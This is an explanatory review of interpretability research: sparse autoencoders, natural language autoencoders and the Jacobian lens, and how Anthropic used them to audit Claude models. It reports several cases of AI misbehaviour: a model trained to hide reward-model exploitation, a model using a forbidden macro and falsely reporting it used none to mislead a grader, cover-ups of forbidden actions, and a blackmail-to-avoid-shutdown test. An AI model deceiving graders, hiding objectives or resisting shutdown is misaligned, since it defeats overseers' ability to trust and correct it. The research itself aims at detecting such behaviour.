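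Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggested that people may find SAE features readable even when the model has learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and trained SAEs on both the original and the randomised models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge model used the descriptions to identify which tokens had activated each feature. In the largest model, features from the random network scored about as well as those from the trained one.

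This is probably because a random network still passes on which token it received. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "apple", and the description "the word 'apple'" will be correct, although it reveals nothing that the model learned. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, scores were close to chance. Heap and colleagues could also distinguish trained models from random ones by counting how many different tokens activated a feature. Features in later layers depended less on single tokens in trained models, but not in random ones.

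Bricken and colleagues had made the same comparison in their one-layer model, where the scores did separate trained from random weights. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but it narrowed in larger models. So a check that worked on a toy model would have given false reassurance at 7 billion parameters. Amplifying the features in Claude 3 Sonnet changed what Claude wrote in ways that fitted their descriptions, so those features aren't meaningless. But a high average readability score is not enough, and researchers should repeat the comparison with random weights at each new size.

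SAEs remain in use. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them a valuable tool and proposed a version based on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Paragraphs instead of features

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, gets an activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and tries to calculate h. Training has two stages:

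1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to h, while the reconstructor continues to improve.

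The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The second stage doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code, for example one in which the order of the paragraphs carries information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

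False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether these patterns hold for the claims an auditor cares about, which concern what the model is planning or suspects. The first-stage summaries may also bias the verbaliser, since they teach it what a model's thoughts are supposed to look like.

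One test repeated an earlier finding on a newer model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the second line. The NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at that point also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, replaced related words such as "carrot", and converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

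Both Claude models planned rhymes, but replacing the activation outright with the one for "mouse" worked consistently on Haiku and failed on Opus. The researchers had trained the Haiku NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They had no earlier result to guide them on Opus and may have chosen the wrong layer.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they later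 found such examples.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. In both cases, the NLA suggested an explanation and the researchers confirmed it with other methods.

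Whether a model suspects that it is being tested is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any token referred to a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said in its output that it might be in a test.

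Two sessions out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation that scores slightly over 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use. The experiments in which the researchers changed the conditions are more convincing. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Making prompts more realistic did not raise the measure on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the decreases were too small to be sure of.

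The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional research paper that the reward models used in training have 52 biases, such as one towards chocolate in recipes. It had also learned to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor had to discover that the model had learned why its odd behaviour would be rewarded. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models.

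This is the best evidence that NLAs can reveal something nobody has labelled in advance. However, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer was likely to represent the biases, and trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose, and would have to train NLAs at several layers or risk missing the objective.

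Training several NLAs would take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the second stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing a 10,000-token conversation at one layer would mean generating 5 million tokens, so the researchers describe only selected parts of long conversations.

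### Words the model could say

A cheaper method followed in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They made a small change to the residual stream at one layer and calculated how this would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and a list of words for any activation h:

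word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to score the next token. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens because a matrix of derivatives like this one is called a Jacobian. The tuned lens, which carried over to Mamba, also turns an early activation into a list of words, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction. In Claude, it tended to show the answer without the steps that led there.

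The Jacobian lens often shows those steps. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In the last few layers it showed only the rest of "crookedly". Larger Claude models tended to be better at holding a concept this way, which is another reason to expect some mechanisms to be hard to find in toy models.

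In another experiment, Sonnet thought of a sport and then named it. Each word in the lens has its own direction, so the researchers could swap two concepts. If an activation measured 3.0 along the "soccer" direction and 0.2 along the "rugby" direction, they swapped the two values and changed nothing else. Sonnet then said it had been thinking of rugby.

The researchers use "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe. It makes up at most 10% of the variance at any layer, but it had much more effect in the swap than the rest. When the researchers split ordinary concept vectors into parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part put the new word among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. The definition explains some of this difference, since the lens selects directions by their average effect on what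 the model says. The mental arithmetic is more informative because the model never had to say "nine".

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which many processes in the brain share a small amount of information. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. They report that Sonnet can still write fluently with its J-space suppressed but has trouble with more complicated internal reasoning. If so, the lens covers the part of a model that matters most for deliberate plans but misses most of what the model represents. The basic version of the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

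### From frontier models to small ones

Researchers developed the Jacobian lens on frontier models, and others have since tried it on small ones, which reverses the usual order. *J-space, open models*, by Elie, is the broadest of these attempts and the least formal. Elie says that Anthropic's model Fable helped design the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Elie calls the work "vibe coded" and claims no expertise in the field, so the results are best treated as leads for specialists to check.

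One result supports the original paper. The layers of Qwen3-1.7B form three blocks, with similar word directions within each block. The block at the output is short, and the long one in the middle could correspond to the workspace. Neighbouring layers in any transformer are similar because each adds only a little to the residual stream, so the strength of this evidence depends on how sharp the boundaries between the blocks are.

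A less favourable result counts against the simplest version of the workspace idea. If the middle layers hold information for later use, a small change there should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. This seemed to be true in prompts of 128 tokens, where the effect in one Qwen model at a distance of 96 tokens was still 56% of the effect at 12. With prompts of 4,096 tokens the figure fell to 26%, and most of the apparent persistence came from the short prompts. Changes to the early layers had the longest-lasting effects. An average over ordinary text may miss the effect, though, because a model that is storing a number may use it only when the task requires it.

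Ayonrinde and Lindsey also showed that an improved version of the lens works on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. This version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It showed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the original. This is better evidence than Elie's experiments that the method carries over, although the lens would work much more easily on a model with 27 billion parameters than on one with 1.7 billion if the ability to hold a concept in mind grows with size.

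### Signals in place of full accounts

None of these methods has given a complete account of how a frontier model does anything. Attribution graphs come closest, for single answers to short prompts. SAEs, NLAs and the Jacobian lens show what a model represents at some point, and interventions can confirm that the representation matters, but these methods don't reveal the whole computation that produced or used it.

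Anthropic's team once aimed for a full account of how models work. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey gave two main reasons why it now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The first is that developers have so far relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down before they answer, and newer models need to write less of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so.

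An incomplete method can be enough for such investigations. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program saying it had used none. It did not write down its reasons, but NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. An investigator can start from such a clue and look for independent evidence, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies. Unhelpful or false descriptions then waste time but do not necessarily lead to a wrong conclusion.

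Continuous monitoring is harder, because a monitor has to catch problems that nobody is investigating. In an Anthropic test, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. The NLA measure flagged this suspicion in fewer responses than a search of the written text did, partly because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.
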